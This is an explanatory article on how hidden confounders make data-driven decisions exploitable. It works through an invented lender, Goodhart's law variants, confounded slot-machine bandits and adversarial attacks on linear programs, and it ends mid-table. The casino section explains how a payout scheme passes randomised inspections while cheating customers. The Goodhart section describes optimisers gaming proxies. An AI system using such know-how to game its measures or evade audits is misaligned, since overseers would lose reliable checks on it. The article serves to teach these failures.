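# How hidden confounders in training data make data-driven decisions exploitable

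## What a hidden confounder is and how it can be exploited

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that causes at least two recorded ones. Because the recorded variables share a cause, they are correlated even if neither affects the other. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) describes a doctor who gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to healthy patients. Even if both kinds of treatment work equally well, the hospital's records will link expensive treatment with bad outcomes. If the records omit how ill each patient was, a model trained on them will learn that link.

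A link like this does not harm a forecast as long as people keep behaving as they did before. But when a bank or a health service bases decisions on it, people have a reason to care what the decision rule rewards. Some know the missing variable, often because it is a fact about themselves, and some can change the recorded input without changing the outcome. Both groups can obtain decisions that the rule's owner would never knowingly have made. An adversary here is anyone who gains from a decision rule's errors and acts on them, even if they intend no harm and break no law.

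The tools for analysing the problem come from causal modelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the field to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright. Unlike an ordinary statistical model, a causal model also predicts what happens when somebody interferes with the system.

### A lender and a harmless habit

An invented lender records two facts about each past borrower: whether they filled in the application in black ink and whether they repaid the loan. The habit of using black ink, X, has no effect on repayment. The records don't show whether the borrower was financially stable, U. Half of all borrowers are stable (U=1) and repay with probability 0.9. The other half repay with probability 0.5. Stability also makes people more likely to use black ink, which 80% of stable borrowers do, compared with 20% of the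 others. On average, a hundred borrowers would break down as follows:

| Borrowers | Number | Number who repay |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, black ink | 40 | 36 |
| Stable, other ink | 10 | 9 |
| Not stable, black ink | 10 | 5 |
| Not stable, other ink | 40 | 20 |

A structural causal model, or SCM, is a set of equations for how such numbers come about. In the definition that Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, an SCM has four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables inside the model; one function for each inside variable, which fixes its value from its causes and from background factors; and a probability distribution over the background variables. All the randomness sits in the background. For the borrowers, let A and B be two independent random numbers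 between 0 and 1, standing for everything else that affects a person's choice of pen and a person's repayment. Then:

- U = 1 with probability 0.5, otherwise 0
- X = 1 if A is below 0.2 + 0.6U, otherwise 0
- Repay = 1 if B is below 0.5 + 0.4U, otherwise 0

The model's graph has one arrow from U to X and another from U to repayment. It has no arrow between X and repayment because X does not appear in the repayment equation, so the two are connected only through U.

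Not every missing variable is a confounder. B is also missing from the lender's files, but it affects only repayment, so it makes forecasts less certain without creating a false link. *Introduction to Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2010) defines a set of variables as causally sufficient if no variable outside the set directly causes more than one variable inside it. The set containing only X and repayment is causally insufficient. Adding U makes it sufficient, even with A and B still unknown.

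Whether a variable is hidden depends on the observer. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a physician who prescribes without access to a patient's DNA, while other physicians have and use that information. Similarly, many borrowers know their own value of U, which the lender cannot see.

### Seeing a habit and imposing it

Of the fifty borrowers in a hundred who use black ink, forty are stable. The lender can therefore expect

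P(repay | X=1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

and, among the fifty who use some other ink, of whom ten are stable,

P(repay | X=0) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58.

These figures are part of the observational distribution P(y|x), which gives how often outcome y occurs among cases where x happened to hold. The lender can get them by counting old files, without knowing U.

Now suppose the lender's branches stock nothing but black pens, so that every applicant uses black ink. The interventional distribution, P(y|do(x)), describes this situation: how often y occurs when somebody imposes x from outside, whatever would have produced it otherwise. In the SCM, imposing X=1 means striking out the equation for X, writing X=1 in its place and leaving the other equations alone. Half the applicants are still stable, so

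P(repay | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

Imposing blue ink would also give 0.70, because ink color is evidence about a person's finances only when the person chooses it. Kaddour and colleagues make the same point with the pressure gauge on an espresso machine. The reading is an excellent guide to the boiler pressure, but breaking the gauge and forcing it to zero does not change that pressure.

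X is a spurious feature, an input that predicts the outcome only because both depend on a hidden confounder. Changing a causal feature, such as financial stability here, changes the outcome.

Besides making a useless thing look useful, confounding can make the worse of two treatments look better. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a clinic where patients' ages are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The physician gives treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if they are younger than 0.4, and patients on treatment 1 recover if they are younger than a lower cutoff, say 0.3. Given to everybody, treatment 0 would cure 40% and treatment 1 would cure 30%. But only old patients receive treatment 0, so none of them recover, while 37.5% of the patients on treatment 1 do. Anyone who reads the records without the ages will pick treatment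 1.

### The people who switch

Suppose the lender needs a repayment rate of 0.75 to break even. It approves applicants with X=1, who repay at a rate of 0.82, and refuses those with X=0, who repay at 0.58. This is a good rule at first. If the lender ignored the ink, it would face a single pool of applicants that repays at 0.70, and it could not lend to anyone. Kaddour and colleagues remark that a model's reliance on spurious associations is a feature rather than a bug, since ignoring them would waste information. This is true for the lender as long as nobody reacts to the rule.

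The refused applicants then learn that black pens help, and they reapply using them. They are the same people, ten stable and forty not, and changing pens does not change their finances. They repay at a rate of 0.58, but the lender forecasts 0.82, which is 0.24 too high.

That error is twice the gap of 0.12 between P(repay | X=1) and P(repay | do(X=1)), and the reason is simple. The figure of 0.70 is an average over everybody, including the fifty people who used black ink all along and for whom the forecast was right:

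0.70 = 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.58.

In general, the average gap equals the error on people who switch multiplied by the share of the population who would have to switch. If only a tenth of the population lacked the habit, the average gap would be a tenth of the error on those who took it up. Adversaries select themselves, and people who already had the habit have no reason to act, so exploitation depends on the outcome for those who switch.

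The difference can change a decision. Suppose the lender has a lower break-even repayment rate of 0.65 and runs an experiment that assigns black pens at random. Borrowers with assigned pens repay at a rate of 0.70, so the lender concludes that it can profitably approve anyone who uses black ink, however they came to use it. But the applicants who actually change pens are the ones it used to refuse, and they repay at a rate of only 0.58, so the lender loses money on them.

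Spirtes treats this quantity as a separate, counterfactual kind of problem, which concerns the effect of assigning a value to people who in fact had a different one. He notes that these people will respond differently from the rest of the population if they differ systematically in other causes of the outcome. He adds that no randomised experiment can estimate the quantity directly. The lender can still work it out from the experiment and the old files together, because X has only two values. The experiment gives 0.70, and the old files give 0.82 and the fifty-fifty split, so by the equation above the quantity must be 0.58.

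The error of 0.24 assumes that stable and unstable applicants are equally likely to switch pens. If only the unstable ones switch, switchers repay at a rate of 0.50 and the error grows to 0.32. If only the ten stable ones switch, they repay at 0.90, and the lender gains customers it should already have been accepting.

With an even mix, about 21 switchers are enough to cancel the lender's surplus on the original fifty black-ink borrowers, because the original borrowers repay at a rate 7 points above break-even and the switchers at a rate 17 points below. If all fifty refused applicants switch and the lender then refits its model, it will find black ink on every form and a repayment rate of 0.70, which is below break-even. It will then stop lending, and the forty stable people who always used black ink will lose their loans too.

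### Why more records of the same kind do not help

The lender's records would look the same in a world with no hidden variable, where black ink really does cause repayment. In that world, a random half of borrowers use black ink, which raises their chance of repaying from 0.58 to 0.82. Out of every hundred borrowers in either world, 41 use black ink and repay, 9 use it and default, 29 use another ink and repay, and 21 use another ink and default. With a million more records, the lender could estimate these proportions more precisely but still couldn't tell which world it was in, because the proportions are the same in both. The difference appears only when borrowers switch to black ink, which leaves their chance of repaying at 0.58 in the first world but raises it to 0.82 in the second.

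Causal researchers say that the effect is not identifiable from such data. Kaddour and colleagues explain that no amount of data will then isolate the causal link. Spirtes (2013), in *Detecting Causal Relations in the Presence of Unmeasured Variables*, says that when there are unmeasured variables, it is in many cases impossible to determine whether one measured variable A causes another, B, whether B causes A, or whether something else causes both. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes learning the true causal function under hidden confounding as challenging and sometimes infeasible.

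Spirtes proves that, under certain conditions, the causal relation can be inferred whether or not there are hidden variables. Different data can also settle the matter. If the lender recorded U, it could compare equally stable borrowers and see that ink makes no difference among them. It could also run the experiment with the pens. If it can do neither, it could assume a limit on how strong the hidden confounding is and compute the worst case within that limit. Each of these options requires data or an assumption that the old two-column file does not contain.

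The usual test of a model, checking it against records set aside during training, does not protect against this exploitation. The lender's held-out records come from the same period as its training records and reflect the same habits, so 82% of the black-ink borrowers in them repay and the model passes. The test shows that the model forecasts repayment well when borrowers aren't rewarded for their choice of ink.

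Spirtes gives an example in which people who drink one or two glasses of red wine a day have fewer heart attacks, but only because some socio-economic factor leads them both to drink wine and to live healthily in other ways. An insurance company that is not trying to change anyone's behaviour can still use wine drinking to set its rates, whether or not wine prevents heart attacks. An epidemiologist who wants to pay people to drink wine can't rely on the old heart attack rate, because the payments change who the wine drinkers are. An insurer that tells people about a discount for wine drinkers has the same problem, because the discount is also a payment for drinking wine. Spirtes also observes that a causal model is hard to check in advance, since its predictions concern a population that may not exist yet.

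### Three ways to exploit the rule

The simplest way to exploit a hidden confounder is to change the input, as the applicants do when they switch to black ink. Economists and computer scientists call this gaming if it improves the prediction but not the outcome, and improvement if it makes the outcome itself better. The adversary only needs to find out that the lender favors black ink, and does not need to know U or even that a confounder exists.

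An adversary who does know U can exploit the rule without changing the input, by choosing which cases to submit to it. Ten of the fifty black-ink borrowers are unstable. Suppose a loan broker can tell which ones, sends those ten to this lender and takes the forty stable ones to a competitor with better terms. Nobody has changed pens and every form is truthful, but the lender still forecasts a repayment rate of 0.82 and gets 0.50. Insurers call this adverse selection. It doesn't require a confounder, because private knowledge of anything that affects repayment is enough, even if that factor doesn't affect the choice of ink.

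An adversary can also exploit ties. Suppose the lender can fund only 25 loans and has 50 black-ink applicants, all rated 0.82. Its model predicts 20.5 repayments from any 25 of them, so it lets a clerk choose. A clerk who knows U and picks the ten unstable applicants plus fifteen stable ones can expect 18.5 repayments, a rate of 0.74, which is just under break-even. Picking only stable applicants would give a rate of 0.90, but the lender's model cannot distinguish the two lists. An adversary can also steer a decision without harming the outcome that the decision-maker measures. Zečević, Dhami and Kersting (2021), in *Can Linear Programs Have Adversarial Examples?*, construct a case in which two allocations of vaccine places score almost the same on recorded health and priority, but one strongly favours the wealthy.

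The lender's records are all accurate, so an audit would find nothing wrong and cleaning the data would not help. This differs from data poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with the training data, for instance by planting false records, so that the model learns something untrue about the past.

Ordinary adversarial examples are more closely related. These are inputs with a tiny, deliberate change that makes a model give the wrong answer. In the classic case, as Zečević and colleagues recount, someone alters a photograph of a dog imperceptibly and an image classifier no longer labels it a dog. Anyone who looks at the picture can see the mistake. With a hidden confounder, the change can be large and visible, such as the use of a black pen, but a person who looks at the form sees no mistake because the form does not show U. The image classifier's decision boundary is wrong, whereas the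 lender's model correctly estimates how often past black-ink borrowers repaid, so making it less sensitive to small changes in its inputs would not fix it. Zečević and colleagues describe their own attacks as using information "outside of the data".

### Goodhart's law

People who work on AI safety met this idea early as Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on an earlier post by Garrabrant and splits the law into four mechanisms. Two of them, the regressional and the extremal, come from selecting hard on an imperfect measure. The other two apply directly to the lender.

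In causal Goodhart, the party that relies on a measure (Manheim and Garrabrant call it the regulator) intervenes in a way that breaks the link between the measure and the goal. One version is metric manipulation, where the regulator sets the measure directly without changing anything else. Their example is a teacher who changes the grades, which doesn't improve what the pupils have learned. The lender that stocks only black pens does the same thing. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) states that when the relationship between proxy and goal is not causal, intervening on one may not affect the other.

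In adversarial Goodhart, an agent whose goals differ from the regulator's causes the collapse. Sometimes the agent selects cases knowing that the regulator will later select on the measure, roughly as the loan broker does. Sometimes the agent responds to an incentive the regulator created. Manheim and Garrabrant call this second pattern a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their model, the agent finds and changes a cause of the measure that was constant or unobserved when the regulator studied the system. Offering credit to anyone with a black pen creates this kind of incentive.

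Their scheme also has a category for the lender's original oversight, the "ignored shared cause", which they distinguish from causal Goodhart. A regulator that overlooks a shared cause and only selects on the measure still has a valid proxy, though selection weakens it. The causal failure occurs only when the regulator or somebody else intervenes. This matches the lender's numbers, where the rule earns money until the pens change hands.

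The paper offers a classification with toy models and no experiments. One commentary, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category. It also raises, less confidently, the concern that this category is defined by who acts, while the other mechanisms are defined statistically. The objection is partly right here, because black ink stops predicting repayment in the same way whether the lender hands out the pens or the applicants buy them. But different people end up with loans. The lender's pens go to everyone, and the repayment rate is 0.70, while the shop's pens go to people the lender had refused, whose rate is 0.58.

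In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) later studied what happens when somebody optimises a measure harder. They prove that the damage depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, and that with long tails, over-optimising the measure can harm the goal instead of merely ceasing to help it. Ink is either black or not, so the lender's case has no tail of extreme values to push towards, but the rule still fails. Manheim and Garrabrant thought all these effects matter more as more power goes into optimising the proxy, and that artificial intelligence therefore made them especially pressing.

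## Slot machines that pay according to the gambler's hidden state

The lender lost money because its applicants knew something it did not. A confounder can also be exploited when the better-informed side sets the outcomes and the other side makes the choices. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino that makes money this way.

The casino is introducing two models of slot machine, M1 and M2. By watching its customers, it has found that two facts together predict which machine a gambler will play: whether the gambler is drunk (D=1) or sober (D=0), and whether a machine is blinking (B=1) or not (B=0). Half of the gamblers are drunk, the lights blink half the time, and neither depends on the other. The choice follows the equation

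X = D xor B,

where "xor" (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of the two is 1, and otherwise gives 0. A 0 means M1 and a 1 means M2. The gamblers don't know that they choose this way.

Bareinboim and colleagues retold the story in 2026 in a way that explains the equation, which otherwise looks arbitrary. In their version, the machines stand in pairs, one blinking and noisy, the other quiet. Sober gamblers are shy and settle at the quiet machine, while drunk ones prefer the blinking one. M1 is the machine a gambler first walks up to, M2 is the one next to it, and B is 1 if M1 blinks.

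The new machines have sensors that detect drunkenness without error, and the casino programs them with these chances of winning:

| | Sober, B=0 | Sober, B=1 | Drunk, B=0 | Drunk, B=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.10 (own choice) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 (own choice) |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 (own choice) | 0.20 (own choice) | 0.40 |

In every column, the gambler's own choice is the worse machine. The casino only has to know the confounders and set payouts accordingly. It doesn't have to influence anyone's choice or falsify any records.

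### What gamblers win and what inspectors find

Gamblers who choose M1 are either sober with B=0 or drunk with B=1, and the two groups are equally large. Their chance of winning is

P(win | X=M1) = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15.

The sum for M2 is the same, so ordinary customers win 15% of the time whichever machine they play.

The law in the story requires a payout rate of at least 30%, and the state sends inspectors. They worry that the casino might treat them better than its customers, so they recruit ordinary players from the floor, pay each one to play a machine picked at random, and write down the results. Random assignment cuts the link between the machine and the player's state, which makes all four columns equally likely:

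P(win | do(X=M1)) = (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30.

M2 also comes out at 0.30, exactly the legal minimum, so the casino passes without the machines having to detect an inspection. About half of the recruits got the machine they would have picked anyway and won 15% of the time. The others got the machine they would have avoided, where the chance of winning is 45%, and this raised the average to the minimum.

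### Why learning algorithms find no better machine

A gambler might hope to beat the casino with a bandit algorithm. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly picks one of several machines ("arms") with unknown win rates and tries to win as often as possible, which means dividing the plays between trying out machines and using the one that looks best. Bareinboim and colleagues ran four standard algorithms in the casino:

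- ε-greedy plays the machine with the best record so far, except for a small share of plays that it makes at random.
- UCB1 adds a margin for uncertainty to each machine's record and plays the machine with the highest total.
- Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each machine's win rate, draws one value from each distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw.
- EXP3 picks at random with weights that depend on past payouts, and its designers meant it to cope even with an opponent who changes the payouts.

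None of the four algorithms did better than choosing a machine by coin flip. They base their choices on past results, which contain no information about whether the next gambler is drunk (D) or the next light is blinking (B). Their choices are therefore independent of D and B, so both machines pay them 30% of the time. The best possible player, who knows D and B on each play, wins 45% of the time. The difference between that player's winnings and an algorithm's is called regret, and here it grows on average by 0.15 wins per play for as long as the algorithm keeps playing.

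Watching other customers doesn't help either, since both machines pay them 15%. But the difference between the 15% and 30% figures is evidence of a confounder, because the two would be equal without one.

### Conditioning on what the player was about to do

The remedy is to use the gambler's own inclination as evidence. Somebody who is about to play M1 doesn't know D or B, but the inclination itself shows that D and B are equal. Instead of asking which machine pays best on average, the player can ask which machine pays best for people who are about to play M1. Bareinboim and colleagues call this the regret decision criterion: choose the action a that maximises

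E(Y_{X=a} | X=x),

where x is the action the player was inclined to take and Y_{X=a} is the outcome the player would get by taking a. If a and x are the same, watching ordinary customers gives the answer, 0.15. If they differ, this is the outcome for those who switch, and the lender's subtraction gives it.

Let q be the win rate of players who were inclined to M1 but play M2 instead. The inspectors' 30% for M2 averages these players equally with those inclined to M2, who win 15%. So 0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × q, and

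q = (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.45.

This matches the table, where the average of 0.50 and 0.40 is 0.45. The result is the same for players inclined to M2, so all players will win three times as often if they play the machine they were not going to play.

The subtraction works because there are only two machines. A more general method is to randomise within each intention by stopping players just before they act, noting which machine they were about to play, and then assigning them a machine at random.

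A reviewer for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, which published its reviews of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* online, objected that drunkenness and blinking lights would be observable in reality, and that a player who saw them could easily beat 30%. The payout table only partly supports this. A player who sees the lights but not the drunkenness can win 35%, by playing M2 when B=0 and M1 when B=1. A player who knows only whether he is drunk wins 30%, because both machines pay 30% to sober players and 30% to drunk ones. A player who sees both can win 45%, and so can one who knows only which machine he is inclined to choose. He can use that inclination even when nobody knows what the confounders are.

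### The simulations

To apply the criterion, Bareinboim and colleagues modified Thompson sampling. Their causal Thompson sampling starts with the win rates of ordinary customers, which it uses as estimates for players who follow their inclination. On each play it observes the player's inclination, compares the estimated win rates for following and defying it, and draws a value for each machine from the results recorded under that inclination. It then multiplies the draw for the machine with the lower estimate by a factor below 1, which is smaller when the two estimates are further apart. With estimates of 0.45 and 0.15, the factor is 0.70. It then plays the machine with the higher value and records the result.

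The simulations compared three algorithms over 1,000 plays and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. Ordinary Thompson sampling ignored the inclination and ended with a regret of 150.47 wins, almost exactly the 150 expected from flipping a coin. A second version treated the inclination as extra context but did not use the customers' win rates, and its regret was 11.03. Causal Thompson sampling, which used both, had a regret of 0.94. Most of the gain therefore comes from using the inclination, and the rest comes from starting with the customers' win rates. In a single run, chance would often hide the difference between the last two, because their results had standard deviations of about 16 and 15 wins.

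In a second experiment, "Paradoxical Switching", customers' observed choices and a randomised trial favour different machines. Customers who choose M1 win 40% of the time and those who choose M2 win 15%, so M1 looks far better. In a randomised trial, M2 does slightly better, at 37.5% against 35%. Players inclined to M1 would win 60% of the time on M2, and players inclined to M2 would win 30% on M1, so both groups should switch. The regrets were 83.56 for ordinary Thompson sampling, 13.39 for the version with context and 4.71 for the causal version.

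Some of the NeurIPS reviewers were unimpressed. One wrote that if the intention can be measured, the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, a well-known problem in which the player sees some relevant fact before each choice. Another pointed out that one could replace the two machines with two new arms, "follow intuition" and "defy intuition", and quickly learn to pull the second. The authors agreed that ordinary contextual methods work once intention counts as context, and said that this was the essence of their proposal. They claimed as new the distinction between the intended action and the executed one, and its use to bring in observational data. That seems a fair account of the contribution, because the change to the algorithm is modest but depends on recognizing that an intention is evidence even when the player overrules it.

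### Four machines

With more than two machines, "do the opposite" is no longer a complete instruction. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim (2017), in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners*, gave the casino four machines, numbered 0 to 3, and a choice equation X = B + 2D, so that each combination of drunkenness and lights leads to a different machine. The chances of winning are:

| Machine played | Inclined to 0 | Inclined to 1 | Inclined to 2 | Inclined to 3 |
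|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Customers who follow their inclination win 20% of the time. Each row averages 0.40, so a randomised trial would show a 40% win rate for every machine, above the legal minimum of 30%. The best strategy is to play the machine after the one they are inclined to choose, going from 3 back to 0, which wins 60% of the time.

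With four machines, the subtraction that solved the two-machine casino gives only an average. For machine 1, it gives a 46.7% win rate across players inclined to the other three machines, which hides that the rate is 60% for one group and 30% for another. Forney and colleagues prove that, for any number of machines, a player can still learn the win rate for each combination of intended and played machine by recording the intention before each play and then varying which machine they play.

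Older data can speed this up. Data from watching customers give the entries on the table's diagonal, where the intended and played machines are the same. The randomised trial gives the average of each row, so a player with good estimates for three of a row's four entries can calculate the fourth. The algorithm combines these calculated values with the player's own results, giving more weight to estimates that vary less. Over 3,000 plays, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, its regret was 42.23, compared with 65.04 for a version that used intentions and customer data but not the trial. A player who ignored intentions would lose about 0.20 wins per play, or about 600 over the same period.

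### What a randomised audit misses

The inspectors correctly measured what people win when a coin chooses their machine, but no customer of the casino plays that way. Randomisation is valuable because it removes the influence of confounders. This casino uses that influence to cheat its customers, so by randomising, the inspectors removed the effect they should have been looking for.

In the 2026 retelling by Bareinboim and colleagues, suspicious patrons first count how often other gamblers win and report 15%. The state dismisses the figure as invalid because it is observational. But how much customers win when nobody interferes is an observational question, so counting is the right way to answer it. The casino might have a defence in the wording of the law, which in the 2015 version sets a minimum "attainable" payout rate, since anybody can attain 30% by flipping a coin.

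Counting wins alone would not reveal the scheme either, because a machine that pays every player 15% of the time would produce the same tally. That machine would also pay 15% of the time in a randomised trial, so an auditor with both figures could tell the two casinos apart. With two machines, equal win rates on the casino floor and in the trial mean that players' inclinations are unrelated to their average winnings. With four, differences between groups could cancel out, so an auditor would need to look at each group separately. The inspectors could have separated the groups with little extra effort by asking each recruit, before assigning a machine, "Which one were you going to play?" They would have found that recruits who got the machine they named won 15% of the time and the rest won 45% of the time.

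### An imitator that outperforms the people it copies

Suppose a developer trains a program on a log of the gamblers' choices and then lets it play in the two-machine casino. The log doesn't contain D or B, so the program learns only that people play each machine half the time. It therefore picks a machine at random and wins 30% of the time, although the gamblers it copies win 15%. If the developer adds sensors for drunkenness and lights, the program can copy the gamblers perfectly, and its win rate falls to 15%.

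A confounder can harm a decision-maker even when their choices carry no information about it. This doesn't happen in the greedy casino, but it does in Paradoxical Switching. A program that reads the customers' records there will always play M1, because M1 paid 40% and M2 paid 15%. Its choice no longer depends on D or B, yet it wins only 35%, less than the 40% in the records and less than the 37.5% it would have won on M2. Making the present choice independent of the confounder protects a player from a casino that pays according to inclination, but it doesn't correct a false impression the player has already got from the records.

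The coin-flipping program avoids the worst payouts because it chooses independently of the gambler's hidden state. But it also gives up the 45% win rate it could get by asking a gambler which machine to avoid.

### When intentions are missing or unreliable

All of this depends on knowing what someone was about to do. One of the NeurIPS reviewers called that a strong assumption. The authors answered that any reasoning agent can be interrupted before it acts, and the choice it was about to make can be treated as its intention. That is easy in a simulation. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) explains what it takes elsewhere, using the example of a car with a computer in the steering wheel that senses which way the driver is turning and can overrule him. This works only if the computer senses the decision accurately and the road conditions don't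 change before it acts.

Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) argue in *Compliance-Aware Bandits* that in medicine, overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical, so the data that the regret decision criterion needs may not exist. They propose using data on whether people follow a recommendation, which is easier to observe. An algorithm recommends a treatment, then records which treatment the patient takes and the result. It can credit the result to the recommended treatment, to the treatment taken, or to a treatment only when the two match.

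Crediting an outcome to the treatment a patient took, rather than to the algorithm's recommendation, can bring the confounder back. In one simulation, half of the patients are rich and healthy and always take the treatment, while the other half are poor and take it only if the algorithm recommends it. The treatment harms everyone, lowering the chance of a good outcome from 100% to 75% for the rich and from 50% to 25% for the poor. If the algorithm recommends it to half of the patients at random, 58% of those who take it do well, compared with 50% of those who don't, because all the rich patients take it. Crediting the outcome to the recommendation gives the right answer, because 50% of patients do well when the treatment is recommended, compared with 62.5% when it isn't.

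Della Penna and colleagues therefore combine the methods. One algorithm runs all three ways of assigning credit and learns which to use, and another falls back on the recommendation-based method as its evidence grows. They tested both on data from a large trial of aspirin and heparin in stroke patients, simulating 10,000 patients at a time. Compared with assigning treatments at random, their algorithms saved 9.2 and 8.9 additional patients, while the best method that ignored compliance saved 7.9. The confidence intervals overlap. The data also did not always show what non-compliant patients had taken, so the simulation assumed they took the opposite treatment. Compliance is weaker evidence than intention, because the algorithm learns of it only after recommending a treatment, and a patient who takes a recommended drug may have intended to take it anyway.

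### Counterfactual decisions since the casino

Bareinboim and colleagues (2026) rename the rule the counterfactual decision criterion. They prove that the best strategy that uses the gambler's inclination is never worse than the best one that ignores it, and that the two are equally good if no hidden confounder affects both action and reward. They also give an algorithm whose average regret per play shrinks towards zero, whereas algorithms that ignore the inclination can lose at least half a win per play indefinitely. The loss in the casino example is only 0.15 wins per play, but it would reach half a win with a machine that always paid players who defied their inclination and never paid the others.

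The guarantee applies to the best strategy, which takes longer to find when there are more combinations of intention and action to try. Skalnes therefore gives a test, based on the causal graph, for whether a player can ignore intentions without doing worse.

People also change their minds while they deliberate. Bareinboim and colleagues count only the final choice as the intention, however the person arrived at it, so an observer who interrupts too early will record the wrong thing. They also extend the method to sequences of decisions, such as ordering stock for a shop. A fully automatic ordering system discards the manager's intended order, even though that order may reflect information the system lacks. A system that takes the intended order as input and corrects it can do better, but it still needs the manager. Bareinboim and colleagues treat this as a trade-off between autonomy and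 performance, and they offer a planning method for systems that can consult a person only a limited number of times.

Skalnes left open another problem, which arises when decisions are made in sequence. If the car's computer changes the driver's choice of turn signal, his next steering intention is a response to the changed signal, so nobody observes how he would have steered if the computer had left the signal alone.

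In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, Park and Lee (2026) warn that a counterfactual with a clear mathematical definition "need not be experimentally available", and they require a statement of what the experimenter can do before any counterfactual action enters the comparison. Their algorithms then remove redundant and inferior actions from those available, while keeping at least one that is optimal. In the casino, the experimenter must be able to stop a gambler between choosing a machine and playing it, and let the gambler play a different one.

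## Vaccine places and routes chosen by a linear program

When a computer makes a choice by solving an optimisation problem, an adversary can look for options that are nearly tied and change a number slightly so that a different one wins. Zečević, Dhami and Kersting first described such an attack in a 2021 preprint, *Intriguing Parameters of Structural Causal Models*, which they later renamed *Can Linear Programs Have Adversarial Examples?* In the journal version, *Structural causal models reveal confounder bias in linear program modelling* (2024), they call it a hidden confounder attack and state a theorem that, under two assumptions and for a certain class of programs, the attack is possible if and only if the model behind the program leaves out a common cause. Their examples point to a real weakness, but the proof does not show that hidden confounders cause it.

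### From records to weights

In a linear program, or LP, the task is to make a weighted sum as large or as small as possible without breaking certain limits, which are also weighted sums. In symbols, the task is to choose x so as to maximise

w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0.

The list x is the decision, and A and b set the limits. The list w determines how much each part of the decision counts. It is usually called the cost vector, even when its entries are benefits.

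Linear assignment and shortest path are two especially common kinds of LP. In linear assignment, x_ij is 1 if worker i gets task j and 0 otherwise, w_ij measures how well worker i suits task j, and the constraints give each worker one task and each task one worker. In the shortest path problem, x_ij is 1 if the route uses the road from i to j and 0 otherwise, w_ij is the length or price of that road, and the constraints make the route leave every town it enters except the last.

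Someone has to work out the weights w, often from records. Zečević and colleagues write this step as w = φ(D), where D is a data set generated by a structural causal model and φ is the procedure that turns the data into weights. This procedure could be a regression or a policy expressed in numbers. If D lacks a variable, φ cannot use it.

Most small changes to w don't change the decision. The permitted values of x form a solid with flat faces, and the solver returns one of its corners. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lin and Liu, 2026) explains that each corner is the best answer for a whole cone of cost vectors, so the answer stays the same as long as w stays inside that cone. Two corners tie where their cones meet, and near that boundary a tiny change in w can switch the decision.

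### When a different solution is a mistake

Anyone can see the classifier's mistake in the altered photograph of the dog. Zečević and colleagues try to apply this idea to LPs by treating w as the photograph, the solver as the classifier and the solution as the label. A small change in w can then produce a new "label". But if two ways of matching workers to tasks have the same total suitability, someone who judges them by that total has no reason to call either one wrong, even if no worker has the same task in both. Zečević and colleagues call this the "missing semantic component". Their remedy is to look at a fact about the matched people that the program leaves out, so that the difference between the two solutions is meaningful if, for example, one favours the rich.

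This argument assumes that w correctly states what the program's owner wants. If w is a forecast, it can be wrong, and then a bad solution is a mistake even without any outside attribute. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) attacks programs that rely on such forecasts. In one test, a neural network takes a terrain map from the video game Warcraft, predicts the cost of crossing each square and passes the costs to a shortest-path program. If a slightly altered map leads to a route that costs more on the real terrain, anyone who knows the terrain can call it an error. Farhat measures such errors by regret, here the extra cost of the route. But regret hardly changes when a program switches between two nearly tied solutions, and the hidden confounder attack relies on such switches.

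### The vaccine places

In the main example, a planner must allocate a limited number of vaccine places during a pandemic, using data on each person's health and priority. Poor health and other factors, such as age, raise priority. Wealth affects both health and priority but is not in the data. Zečević and colleagues write that a simple regression on these data reveals a causal relation between health and priority. It cannot do so while wealth is hidden, because wealth alone could produce the correlation.

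The planner's policy gives people in poor health high priority for places and lets the others wait. The function φ turns this policy into weights for an assignment problem. An adversary then changes the weights slightly. The new allocation scores almost as well as the old one and still gives places to the people in greatest need, but it shifts places markedly towards wealthy people.

The solver's answer stays constant as w changes and then jumps, so it gives no useful gradient for finding the right change. Zečević and colleagues therefore smooth the solver by adding random noise to w 15 times, solving the program each time and averaging the answers. The average changes gradually with w, so it has a useful gradient, and the adversary takes a small step along it.

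A smaller, invented case shows the attack without this machinery. Four applicants compete for two places:

| Applicant | Score | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 20 |
| B | 0.701 | 30 |
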